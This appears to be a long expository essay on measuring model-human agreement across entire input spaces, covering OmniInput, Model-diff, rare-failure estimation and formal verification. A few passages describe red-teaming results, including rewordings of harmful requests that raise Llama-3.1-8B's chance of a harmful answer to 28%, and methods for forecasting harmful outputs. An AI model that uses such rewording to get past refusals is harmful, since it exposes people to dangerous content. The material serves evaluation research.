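The output distribution ρ(z) gives the number of possible inputs at each output, but not how many of those inputs people would accept. OmniInput, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 and revised in 2024, combines this distribution with a few human labels to estimate precision and recall over the whole input space. Its findings of very low precision are fairly convincing, but its recall estimates are much weaker.

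### From labels to a curve

For a classifier that decides whether an image is a handwritten 1, the method works as follows:

1. Sample images across the whole range of logits, and estimate ρ(z), the number of possible images in each bin.
2. Show people some of the sampled images from each bin. They score each image from 0 (not a 1 at all) to 1 (clearly a 1). The average score in a bin is its precision per bin, r(z).
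3. Choose a threshold λ, and combine the bins at or above it, giving each r(z) a weight of ρ(z).
4. Repeat step 3 for other thresholds, and plot precision against recall.

The formulas are:

precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), with both sums over z ≥ λ

recall(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / N, with the sum over z ≥ λ

Here N is the number of images in the whole input space that people would accept as a 1. For language models, a low negative log-likelihood (NLL) counts as acceptance, so the sums run over z ≤ λ instead.

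The weights matter because the bins differ so much in size. Suppose a classifier accepts the images in these three (invented) bins:

| Logits | Possible images | r(z) | Images that people also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Higher | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Highest | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |

People accept 3,090 of the 1,010,100 images, so precision is 0.3%. The unweighted average of the three r(z) values is 37%, more than 100 times the true precision. Raising the threshold to leave out the largest bin increases precision to 21%, but the model then accepts only 2,090 of the 3,090 good images. With only the top bin, precision is 90%, but the model accepts only 90 good images.

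Real bins can differ in size by hundreds of powers of ten. In that case, the largest accepted bin contains far more inputs than all the others combined, and precision is almost equal to r(z) in that bin. Even a large error in ρ(z) then has little effect on precision, as long as the sampler correctly identifies the largest bin. Recall is more sensitive, because if the estimate of ρ(z) for a bin is ten times too high, so is the estimated number of good images in it.

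### Why recall has no absolute scale

To calculate N, researchers would also need to know how many good images the model rejects. Suppose the classifier in the example rejects a billion images. If one in a million of these is a good 1, N is 4,090 and recall is 76%. If one in a thousand is good, N is about a million and recall is 0.3%. A sample of 100 rejected images would probably contain no good ones either way, so researchers could not use it to tell the two cases apart.

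Liu and colleagues therefore leave out the division by N and report recall only up to an unknown constant, which is the same for every model with the same input space and human standard. Their figures can show that one model accepts twice as many good images as another, but not what fraction of the good images either model accepts.

### Digit networks with similar test scores

The networks in the 2023 version of OmniInput performed almost identically on ordinary test digits, but their precision-recall curves over the whole input space were very different. The plain convolutional network (CNN) had almost zero precision because hardly any of the images it accepted showed a recognisable digit.

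Liu and colleagues also trained networks with noise. This helped a ResNet, but the CNN's precision stayed near zero. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks on fooling images, which helped AlexNet but not their digit classifier. Training on meaningless images therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem. The difference between the ResNet and the CNN may come from their designs, but ruling out chance would take several training runs of each.

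For one of the networks, a plain multi-layer network, the estimates of r(z) settled after 40 to 50 labels per bin. That is a modest amount of work, but the estimates are still rough. If half the images in a bin are good, 50 labels give r(z) to within about 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

Liu and colleagues also tested an automatic score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers often use to rate generated images. It runs two collections of images through a network trained on photographs, and compares the features that the network extracts:

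FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. A low value means the collections are similar.

FID scores were similar for samples that people found meaningless and samples that clearly showed digits. One likely reason is that small grey digits are unlike the photographs from which FID's network learned its features. FID also rates a whole collection, so it can't be used to identify which images in a mixed bin are good. Human scores are still needed, at least for these images.

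### When none of the samples is good

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs. They examined about 100 samples per bin and again reported almost zero precision. How close to zero depends on the number of samples. If a share r of the images in a bin are good, the probability that n independent samples include no good image is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for r at the 95% confidence level:

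r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 100 sampled images is good, up to about 3% of the images in the bin could still be good. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels.

This uncertainty hardly affects precision, since 3% is also very low, but it can greatly affect recall. Suppose bin A contains 10¹⁰⁰ times as many images as bin B, 90% of the images in B are good, and 100 samples from A include no good ones. If just one in 10⁹⁰ of A's images is good, A still contains about ten billion times as many good images as B. No feasible number of labels would reveal them, and a calculation that sets r(z) to 0 in bin A would miss nearly all the good images the model accepts.

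Such differences in size are realistic. The counts can also be far off, as with the impossible ratio in the sampler study, and this adds to the error in recall.

### The missing "neither" answer

A two-class classifier has to put every image in one of its classes, and nearly all possible images are noise. The class that receives most of the noise will have practically zero precision over the input space, no matter how well the classifier sorts real digits.

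The precision-recall curve of the CNN that Liu and colleagues sampled depends on which class, 0s or 1s, the researchers choose to test. The network gave most noise even more negative logits than it gave real 0s, so as a detector of 0s it would have almost no precision at any threshold. As a detector of 1s, it rejects most of the noise, and its precision depends on the much rarer images with positive logits.

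A classifier can be confident about noise because it only has to compare the two classes. If 0s and 1s are equally common, the ideal logit is:

z = ln(p(x | 1) / p(x | 0))

Here p(x | 1) is the probability that someone writing a 1 would produce image x, and p(x | 0) is the same for a 0. Suppose a noise image has p(x | 1) = 10⁻¹⁰²⁴ and p(x | 0) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The image practically never occurs in either class, but its logit is −55, which is an extremely confident prediction of 0.

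Liu and colleagues call the poor results of their text classifier understandable, because classifiers learn only the probability of each class for inputs like those in the training data. To handle arbitrary inputs, a model would also have to learn p(x), the probability of the input itself, so that it could recognise inputs that belong to neither class.

This is a reasonable explanation, but it means OmniInput tests such classifiers on something they were not trained to do. A confident yes to "Is this a 1?" is still a simple mistake when the image is noise, because nearly everyone would immediately say no. But if the question is "Is this a 0 or a 1?", noise has no correct answer, and people would have to guess too. The human scores in OmniInput fit only the first question.

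A fairer test would let the classifier decline to answer, for example when p(x) is low. The results with controversial stimuli suggest this could help, since the models that agreed best with people overall were at least partly generative.

### A text classifier that relies on keywords

In the 2024 version of OmniInput, Liu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. It was 91% accurate on the usual data. They then sampled texts of 66 word pieces, the maximum length in that data, with about 200 in each of 15 bins. They also sampled texts of ten word pieces, which is closer to the length of a typical sentence.

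At a logit of 7, which means strongly positive, the published samples are lists of unrelated words, including one that begins "positive dazzling textual quilt shale funk". Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies mainly on positive keywords rather than grammar or sentence structure. This seems right, but the samples don't clearly show that the classifier disagrees with people. DistilBERT has no "neither" option, and a person who had to call this text positive or negative might well choose "positive" because of the same words.

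The published samples also suggest a problem with the sampling. Four of the five long texts begin with the same three words, and the fifth begins with a different word followed by the same two. A sampler changes a text step by step, so samples taken too close together can be partial copies of each other. If 100 samples without a good input contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper limit for r rises from 3% to 26%.

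### Likely texts that people can't understand

Language models don't have the "neither" problem, because the NLL already measures how well a text fits what the model learned. A low NLL for gibberish is therefore a real disagreement with people. Annotators score how understandable each text is, and r(z) is the average score of texts with an NLL near z.

Liu and colleagues first checked r(z) on the eight-digit sequences, which a program can score without human judgment. The sampled values were again very close to the true ones. The method therefore works when the sampler covers the space well and the labels are certain.

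They then applied it to two sizes of GPT-2 and to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, with bins 0.1 wide and 30 labels per bin:

| Models | Word pieces per text | NLL range | Labels per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 2.0–4.0 | 600 | High precision for both, with no clear winner |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 4.0–5.0 | 300 | Low precision for both, but medium did better |
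| Llama 1 and Llama 2 | 25 | 3.5–4.5 | 300 | Llama 1 did better |

The results cover only texts within these NLL ranges. The excluded texts at the low end mostly repeat words. The model assigns them very high probability, but people find them meaningless, so excluding them removes one of the clearest disagreements between the model and people.

Including them would probably lower precision a lot at the strictest thresholds but hardly change it at an NLL of 4, because the number of texts grows quickly with NLL. We can roughly estimate this growth from the temperatures that the same group used to sample these texts, which ranged from 0.01 to about 0.056. A sampler at temperature T mostly visits texts where ln ρ(z) rises by about 1/T per unit of NLL. This suggests that ln ρ(z) rises by at least 18 per unit, so each bin contains at least six times as many texts as the one below it.

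The highest bin then contains at least five sixths of all the texts in the range, so the estimate of overall precision depends mainly on that bin's 30 labels out of the 600. An estimate from 30 labels can be off by up to about 18 percentage points, again at the 95% level, which could change which of two similar models ranks higher.

The Llama result is also hard to interpret. Fewer of Llama 2's texts were understandable, even though it is the newer model. But a fixed NLL range may not be equally strict for both models. If Llama 2 gives ordinary sentences a lower NLL than Llama 1 does, more of its good texts will fall below 3.5, where nobody labelled them. Its lower precision between 3.5 and 4.5 would then not mean that it agrees less with people overall.

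Liu and colleagues had two people label the same texts in six bins, with NLLs from 3.5 to 4.1. The average scores were between 0.19 and 0.26, and the reported variation between the two people was 0.01 to 0.05. This suggests that r(z) does not depend strongly on who does the labelling, but two people is a very small sample. Their averages could also match if they disagreed about individual texts. For example, if each person accepted a random quarter of the texts, their averages would be the same, but only about 6% of the texts would be accepted by both. A measure of agreement on individual texts, such as Cohen's kappa, would detect this.

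Reading the samples can also reveal problems nobody planned to test for. GPT-2 small repeatedly produced email addresses before a certain greeting, and other texts combined company names with street addresses. Liu and colleagues say the models may have leaked private training data. But the company names and addresses did not seem to belong together, so the model may just as well have made up the combinations.

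### Comparing two models through the inputs they share

In OmniInput, people label different inputs for each model, because each model's own outputs guide the sampling. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing models this way is fair. If two models search the same internet for fluent sentences, and one returns repeated words while the other returns mostly fluent sentences, the second has done better even though the two returned different text.

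This argument works for precision. Comparing recall also requires counts on a common scale, and a sampler that covers only part of the output range gives each model's counts on a scale of its own. Liu and colleagues solve this with inputs that both models place in the chosen range. In their example, model 1 places 500 inputs in the range, model 2 places 200 there, and 100 inputs are in both groups:

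| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the range (unknown in practice) | 500 | 200 |
| Inputs sampled | 50 | 50 |
| Sampled inputs that the other model also places in the range | about 10 | about 25 |
| Sampled inputs divided by shared inputs | 5 | 2 |

The ratio of 5 to 2 matches the true ratio of 500 to 200, and finding it did not require counting all the inputs. But 50 samples would be too few, because the number of shared inputs among model 1's samples could easily be 7 or 13 instead of 10, which would change the 5 to 7.1 or 3.8. The method also fails if the models share no inputs, and it is unreliable if they share very few.

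### Counting where two models differ

Model-diff, which Liu and colleagues published in December 2024, uses the same idea to count how much two models differ from each other. For each sampled text, it calculates:

D = NLL_A − NLL_B

Suppose model A specialises in computer code and model B in mathematics. The text "i=i+1" is ordinary code but a false equation, so its NLL is low under A and high under B, which makes D strongly negative.

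The method samples texts that model A places in the chosen NLL range, counts how many have a higher NLL under B and how many have a lower one, and divides each count by the number of shared texts in the sample. It then does the same for B's texts, comparing their NLL under A. Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 texts from A, of which 80 are shared. B gives a higher NLL to 60 of the 100 and a lower one to 40, so the ratios are 60/80 = 0.75 and 40/80 = 0.5. Of 300 texts from B, 200 are shared. A gives a higher NLL to 150 of the 300 and a lower one to the other 150, so both ratios are 150/200 = 0.75.

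For real models, they scaled the results so that the first count is 1:

| A and B | A's texts, higher NLL under B | A's texts, lower NLL under B | B's texts, lower NLL under A | B's texts, higher NLL under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 word pieces | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 word pieces | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama 1 and Llama 2, 25 word pieces | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

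In all three comparisons, each model gives a higher NLL to nearly all of the other model's texts. With 100 word pieces, GPT-2 medium seems to place about 30 times as many texts in the range as GPT-2 small.

But the published values of D cast doubt on this factor of 30. D ranged from −2.25 to −0.25 for texts sampled from GPT-2 small, and from 0.25 to 1.25 for texts sampled from GPT-2 medium. A shared text has the same D whichever sampler finds it, so if both samplers drew evenly from their models' texts, the shared texts in the two samples should have similar values of D. Because the two ranges don't overlap, the samplers almost certainly reached different parts of the shared set, so the shared texts don't provide a common scale.

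With 25 word pieces, the ranges of D overlap slightly, so there is no such contradiction. But at most about 3% of each model's texts are shared, because for GPT-2, the shared texts with a lower NLL under medium are all part of the second count in the table (0.02), and those with a lower NLL under small are all part of the third (0.01). The whole comparison depends on how well the samplers cover these shared texts.

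Liu and colleagues also had people label some of the 25-piece texts on which the GPT-2 models differed by 0.6 to 1. Precision was 0.56 for GPT-2 small's texts and 0.58 for GPT-2 medium's, and relative recall was 0.32 and 0.57, respectively. They concluded that GPT-2 medium agrees better with people.

Since precision is almost the same, this conclusion depends on recall, and recall depends on which differences they included. Dividing recall by precision gives the relative number of texts in each group, 0.57 for small and 0.98 for medium. If these figures use the same scale as the table, the labelled range covers 57% of GPT-2 small's disagreements but 95% of GPT-2 medium's. Assuming the same precision outside the range, recall over all the disagreements would be similar, at 0.56 for small and 0.60 for medium. GPT-2 medium could still be better, because the texts that differ by more than 1 may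 be less understandable, but somebody would have to label them to check.

Model-diff also has a use that needs no human labels. Liu and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of GPT-2 small and compared this copy with the original. The original gave a lower NLL to almost all of the noisy copy's texts, whereas the separately trained models gave each other's texts a higher NLL. Liu and colleagues suggest this pattern may be a sign that someone has copied a model and disguised it.

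### Use of the method since 2023

A 2025 journal version of OmniInput by Liu and colleagues also covers versions of OLMo, an open language model. The easily found follow-ups, including Model-diff, all come from the same group. There seems to be no independent replication, though other researchers may have used the method in less visible work. Outside researchers can't run gradient-based samplers on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

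## Choosing which inputs count and how much

Agreement between a model and people across all inputs is an average, so its value depends on how much each input counts. Let w(x) be the weight of input x, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let a(x) be 1 if the model agrees with people on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

agreement = Σ w(x) a(x), summed over every input x in the input space

Suppose that a classifier for the digit 1 errs on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of distorted ones, and wrongly accepts all noise as a 1. Three choices of weights give this one model very different scores:

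| | Error rate | Weight if only clear images count | Weight with 5% distorted images | Weight if all possible images count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.1% | 100% | 95% | almost 0 |
| Distorted images | 5% | 0 | 5% | almost 0 |
| Noise | 100% | 0 | 0 | almost 100% |
| **Agreement** | | 99.9% | 99.7% | almost 0 |

Even small changes in the weights can matter. When distorted images make up 5% of the total, they cause 72% of the errors, and doubling their share to 10% would raise total errors by about 70%. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by publishing the three error rates separately, but they still have to decide which images belong in each group.

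### Counting every input equally

In OmniInput, Liu and colleagues give every possible image the same weight. They borrow this rule from physics, where the principle of equal a priori probabilities treats all states open to an isolated system as equally likely. The rule requires no guess about how people will use the model and largely removes the bias of people choosing the test images, although people still have to score the samples. In Model-diff, Liu and colleagues add that users can type anything into a public language model, so a benchmark designed around foreseen situations may miss unexpected behaviour.

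The main objection is that the score depends almost entirely on noise. If the classifier in the example rejected all noise instead of accepting it, its agreement would rise from almost 0 to almost 100%, even if it got every clear digit wrong. OmniInput's precision and recall give no credit for rejecting noise, but they still penalize a model that accepts it.

The result also depends on how a file stores the image. If a pixel's 256 grey levels are proportional to the amount of light, half of them are below half of the maximum light. Common formats use more levels for dark shades, so about 73% are below that point. Suppose a model agrees with people only on images in which most pixels are below half of the maximum light. If all possible 784-pixel images count equally, the model's agreement is about 50% on the proportional scale and practically 100% on the common one.

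Resolution matters in a similar way. If images can be either 28 by 28 or 56 by 56 pixels, there are about 10⁵⁶⁶⁴ times as many of the larger ones, so with equal weights the smaller ones have practically no influence. A language model's word pieces can often spell the same sentence in several ways, and that sentence is then counted several times. Unlike the states of a physical system, the possible images and texts depend on a format that an engineer chose.

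### Weights from use, from models and from known examples

An alternative is to weight inputs by how often users send them. A developer can measure the error rate that users experience by testing the model on a random sample of past queries. But this works only as long as users keep sending the same kinds of input. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of question, which accounts for one in ten million queries. Those failures add almost nothing to the error rate. If people discover this kind of question and it grows to 1% of queries, it adds one percentage point.

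*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but notes that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests a distribution wide enough to give every input that might occur after release at least a small probability. Such a distribution can include unforeseen inputs, but someone still has to decide how small their probabilities should be.

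For text, Liu and colleagues rejected using all sequences of word pieces because most of them are random. Instead, they used texts to which a model assigns high probability, meaning a low negative log-likelihood (NLL). This removes most of the gibberish, but it makes the test depend partly on the model being tested. If a model has learned hardly any Welsh, it will assign a high NLL to clear Welsh sentences, and its test will leave them out. Model-diff reduces this problem by drawing texts from each of two models, but it still misses clear texts to which both models assign a high NLL.

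Researchers can also start from inputs with known answers and create small variations, as in the prompt families of Humanity's First Exam. This shows whether a correct answer depends on the exact wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and a 28% chance when given the worst rewrite, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances.

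Failing to refuse is a different problem from a simple mistake, but the example shows why testing a single wording can be misleading. The lower estimate is uncertain because the researchers checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary answers per request, far too few to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁷. The rise is still real if the original wording rarely produces a harmful answer and the new wording often does.

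Small variations on existing images cover very few of the possible images. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) calculated what share of possible images lie within 16 grey levels per pixel of any of 40,152 ImageNet test images. Their formula gives at most about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴, although the exponent they print is 4494. Most of the images left out are noise, so omitting them matters little, but nearly all other clear photographs are left out too. For example, if a bird turns its head, many pixels change by more than 16 grey levels.

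### Every input on which people agree

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which any image could count, provided that people agreed on what it showed. Participants would build classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to each classifier and could submit any picture, including photographed, altered or generated ones. An attack would succeed if all the human judges agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two objects and the classifier confidently named the other.

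At least three people would judge each picture. They could answer "definitely yes" only if they were confident that no other judge would say no. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and drawings and toys did not count. To stop classifiers from always abstaining, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first classifier to go 90 days without a confident mistake would win the main prize.

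These rules come close to the definition of a simple mistake, and they need no weights on the inputs, because one mistake defeats a classifier. But like other searches for failures, the contest can't show how common mistakes are or prove that an undefeated classifier makes none.

The contest also leaves out some inputs on which people agree. A classifier is not penalized for confidently calling noise a bird, although nearly everyone would say that noise shows neither a bird nor a bicycle. The contest also excludes drawings and half-hidden bicycles, which can be perfectly clear to people.

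Three judges are also too few to show that nearly everyone would agree. More judges would help, but people can only judge the pictures they are shown, so nobody can list all the pictures on which people agree or sample from them at random.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Once researchers have chosen a distribution of inputs, they can estimate how often the model fails on it. A random sample is enough if failures are common. But a model that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in ten million still fails 100 times a day, and a tester sampling at random would need an average of ten million questions to see one failure.

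Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one, then after N draws:

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the draws on which the model fails

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the new distribution makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely. About 10% of the draws then fail, and each counts as 1/100,000, so the estimate is about one in a million. But if the new distribution almost never produces some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and this may not be visible in the sample.

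Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the rates of rare failures on small language models with one, two or four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. A model "failed" if its most likely continuation was a particular word piece. To find the true failure rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected word pieces with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so random sampling would usually have found no failures.

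The importance sampling used the gradient to find input words that made the chosen word piece more likely. One version adjusted the probabilities at each position in the text separately. A second version changed one word piece at a time while taking the rest of the text into account, so it could also find word pieces that have this effect only in combination. The second version did best on the largest of the three models.

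They also tested activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any failing input. Their main version records a model's internal activity just before its final step for 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part to create 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the failure.

Suppose a failure requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each found in one of 10,000 inputs. The 65,536 records will contain about six or seven of each. Pairing them gives about 43 failing combinations among the 4.3 billion, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. The true rate is higher if they tend to occur together and lower if they rarely do.

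On the four-layer model, the better version of importance sampling was typically off by a factor of about 5, and activation extrapolation by a factor of about 9. Always guessing the same well-chosen number would have been off by a factor of about 14. These factors come from the average squared errors of the logarithms.

The errors would probably be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to true probabilities for other word pieces. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that someone who needs the estimates would not have these true probabilities. When they repeated the test without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero, while activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high.

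Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into several more common steps. If an internal state has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of eight levels once it has passed the one before, the chance of passing them all is 10⁻⁸. The method repeatedly discards the states that fall short and makes varied copies of the others. Its estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more between word pieces.

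Which method came out ahead depended on the cost of each kind of error. One of the scores, Itakura–Saito loss, is:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Here p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. Activation extrapolation did better than multilevel splitting on this score because it tended to overestimate. On scores that penalize overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did better or about as well. Someone who must not miss a danger may reasonably prefer activation extrapolation despite its bias.

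Activation extrapolation may also help where failing inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No known search can find an input that produces a given output, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

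In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how a network's weights transform the distribution of its inputs, layer by layer, without using any samples. For small networks with random weights, the method kept relative error under 30% for probabilities about 100 times too low for random sampling to estimate with the same amount of computing. But it has good guarantees only for untrained networks, and the inputs had to follow a simple bell-curve distribution.

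### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A language model's answers to the same question vary, so a question can have a small chance of getting a bad answer. Jones and colleagues measured this chance for a limited number of questions and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more questions.

The method relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by about the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) among 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) among 100,000.

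To test this, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. The predictions were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

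In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were much higher in this test, which probably made them easier to predict.

No test increased the number of questions more than about 1,000-fold or changed the kind of question. The method could also predict the worst result on a large set of easy questions from a small, representative sample of them.

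Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed for each question. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They used a penalty to keep the copy close to the original, because a copy that learns to fail in only one way leads to unreliable estimates.

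Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average, and each estimate used only 128 samples after training. This is impressive for such rare events, but both models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the method needs access to a model's weights.

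### When a person has to recognise the failure

A program can check whether a model produced a certain word piece, but only people can ultimately decide whether it gave a wrong answer that nearly everyone would get right. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model as the judge, for example by asking GPT-4 whether code contains bugs. The estimated failure rate then depends heavily on the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in ten million, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

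Importance sampling has an advantage here because it produces concrete failures that people can check, whereas activation extrapolation produces no real inputs. If the judge marks 10% of 1,000 sampled answers as wrong, people need to examine only about 100 answers to remove the false alarms. They would also have to check some of the other 900 for mistakes that the judge missed.

### Proving an answer for every input in a region

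Formal verification tries to prove that a model gives a particular answer on every input in a region. If the proof succeeds, the failure rate in that region is zero under any weighting of the inputs.

Interval bound propagation is a simple method that calculates the lowest and highest value each part of a network can take. If one unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must be between 0.2 and 0.9. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits for the final logit. If the lower limit is above the threshold, the network accepts every image in the region. A single proof can cover all 10²³⁶ or more barely different versions of one handwritten 1.

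The calculated limits are often too wide, because the method ignores how the units' outputs depend on each other. Suppose one unit outputs a, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and another outputs −a. Their sum is always 0, but the method gives limits of −1 and 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a failed proof doesn't show that the model makes a mistake. Exact methods split the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with every unit. Most successful proofs therefore cover small networks or networks trained to be easy to verify.

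A proof also needs a precise statement. To rule out simple mistakes, researchers would have to prove that the model answers "bird" on every image that nearly all people recognise as a bird, but nobody has a formula that picks out those images. Researchers usually take one labelled photograph and assume that its label holds for every image within a few grey levels of it. This assumption is reasonable for very small changes, but it leaves out almost all other pictures of birds.

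The assumption becomes false if the region is too large. If every pixel can change by 128 grey levels, a completely grey image lies in the region around every possible picture. No classifier could then label everything near a certain 1 as a 1 and everything near a certain 0 as something else, because the grey image is near both. The largest sensible region is smaller than this, and its size differs from picture to picture because a faint stroke disappears with a smaller change than a dark one.

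A second network trained on human answers could supply the missing formula. The proof would then show that the two networks agree throughout the region, but they could still share a mistake that any person would notice.

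## What agreement and disagreement show about how a model works

A model's errors show what it did, but researchers often use them to draw conclusions about how it works. One common argument goes from an error that people would not make to a missing ability:

1. People answer a question correctly, and the model answers it wrongly.
2. Any system with the ability to answer it would have got it right.
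3. So the model lacks the ability.

Another goes from shared errors to a shared way of working:

1. The model gets the same questions wrong as people do.
2. Only a system that works as people do would make those errors.
3. So the model works as people do.

The second step is the weak one in both arguments, because a system can fail a test of an ability it has, and two systems can make the same errors for different reasons.

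An error is stronger evidence for a conclusion the less likely the error would be if the conclusion were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states more generally that data that agree with a claim are evidence for it only if the method could have revealed the claim to be false. Suppose a model without some ability would fail a test 90% of the time. If a model with the ability would also fail 60% of the time because the answer format is awkward, a failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by only 1.5. If a model with the ability would fail just 5% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by 18.

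### Failing a test without lacking the ability

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to the failures of neural networks. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has probably just slipped, while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

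Psychologists who study infants need this distinction all the time. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when researchers show them an object floating in midair, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

GPT-5's failures on screenshots are a similar case, since most of them disappeared once Jahin and Parvez marked the two candidate elements.

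One of Firestone's three proposals for fairer comparisons between people and machines is to give the machine human limitations. A network receives every detail in an image file, while a person sees the picture on a screen and through an eye that blurs much of it. Some differences between people and networks may therefore arise in the eye rather than in how the mind processes the picture. The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues supports this, because image changes designed to fool networks that had a simulated retina also influenced people. So does the later finding that blurring pictures makes a model's errors more like people's.

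Game-playing programs sometimes use strategies that human experts find nonsensical, but many of these programs can see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. People with those advantages might also play strangely.

Another proposal is to give people the same limitations as the machine when comparing the two. An ImageNet classifier can't describe a meaningless pattern as "grey bars on a swirling background", because it has to choose one of its 1,000 labels. Firestone cites the experiment in which people chose labels for fooling images from a list, although the results of Dujmović and colleagues weaken that evidence. Having to choose from a fixed list probably explains some of the strange labels, but not the network's near-total confidence in them.

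The last proposal is to test the same ability in people and networks with different materials. Researchers who study how rewards affect learning give water to rodents and stickers to children, because the reward has to matter to the learner. Firestone's example from vision concerns small patches cut from photographs, which researchers first chose by testing people. People recognise the object in a patch almost perfectly until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy on the same patches fell only gradually. When another team chose patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy collapsed just as sharply. What seemed to be a basic difference in how people and networks recognise objects may therefore have come from how the patches were chosen.

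That result comes from the work behind *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020). Its checklist asks researchers to:

- isolate the property they want to compare
- give both systems equivalent conditions
- distinguish mechanisms that a task requires from those that are merely enough to solve it
- test whether a mechanism also works in other settings
- avoid interpreting a machine's behaviour as if it were a person's.

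The network's accuracy fell in the same way as people's, but the network and the people needed different patches, so they still relied on different parts of the pictures. This shows why the second point matters, and also the limits of a fairer test.

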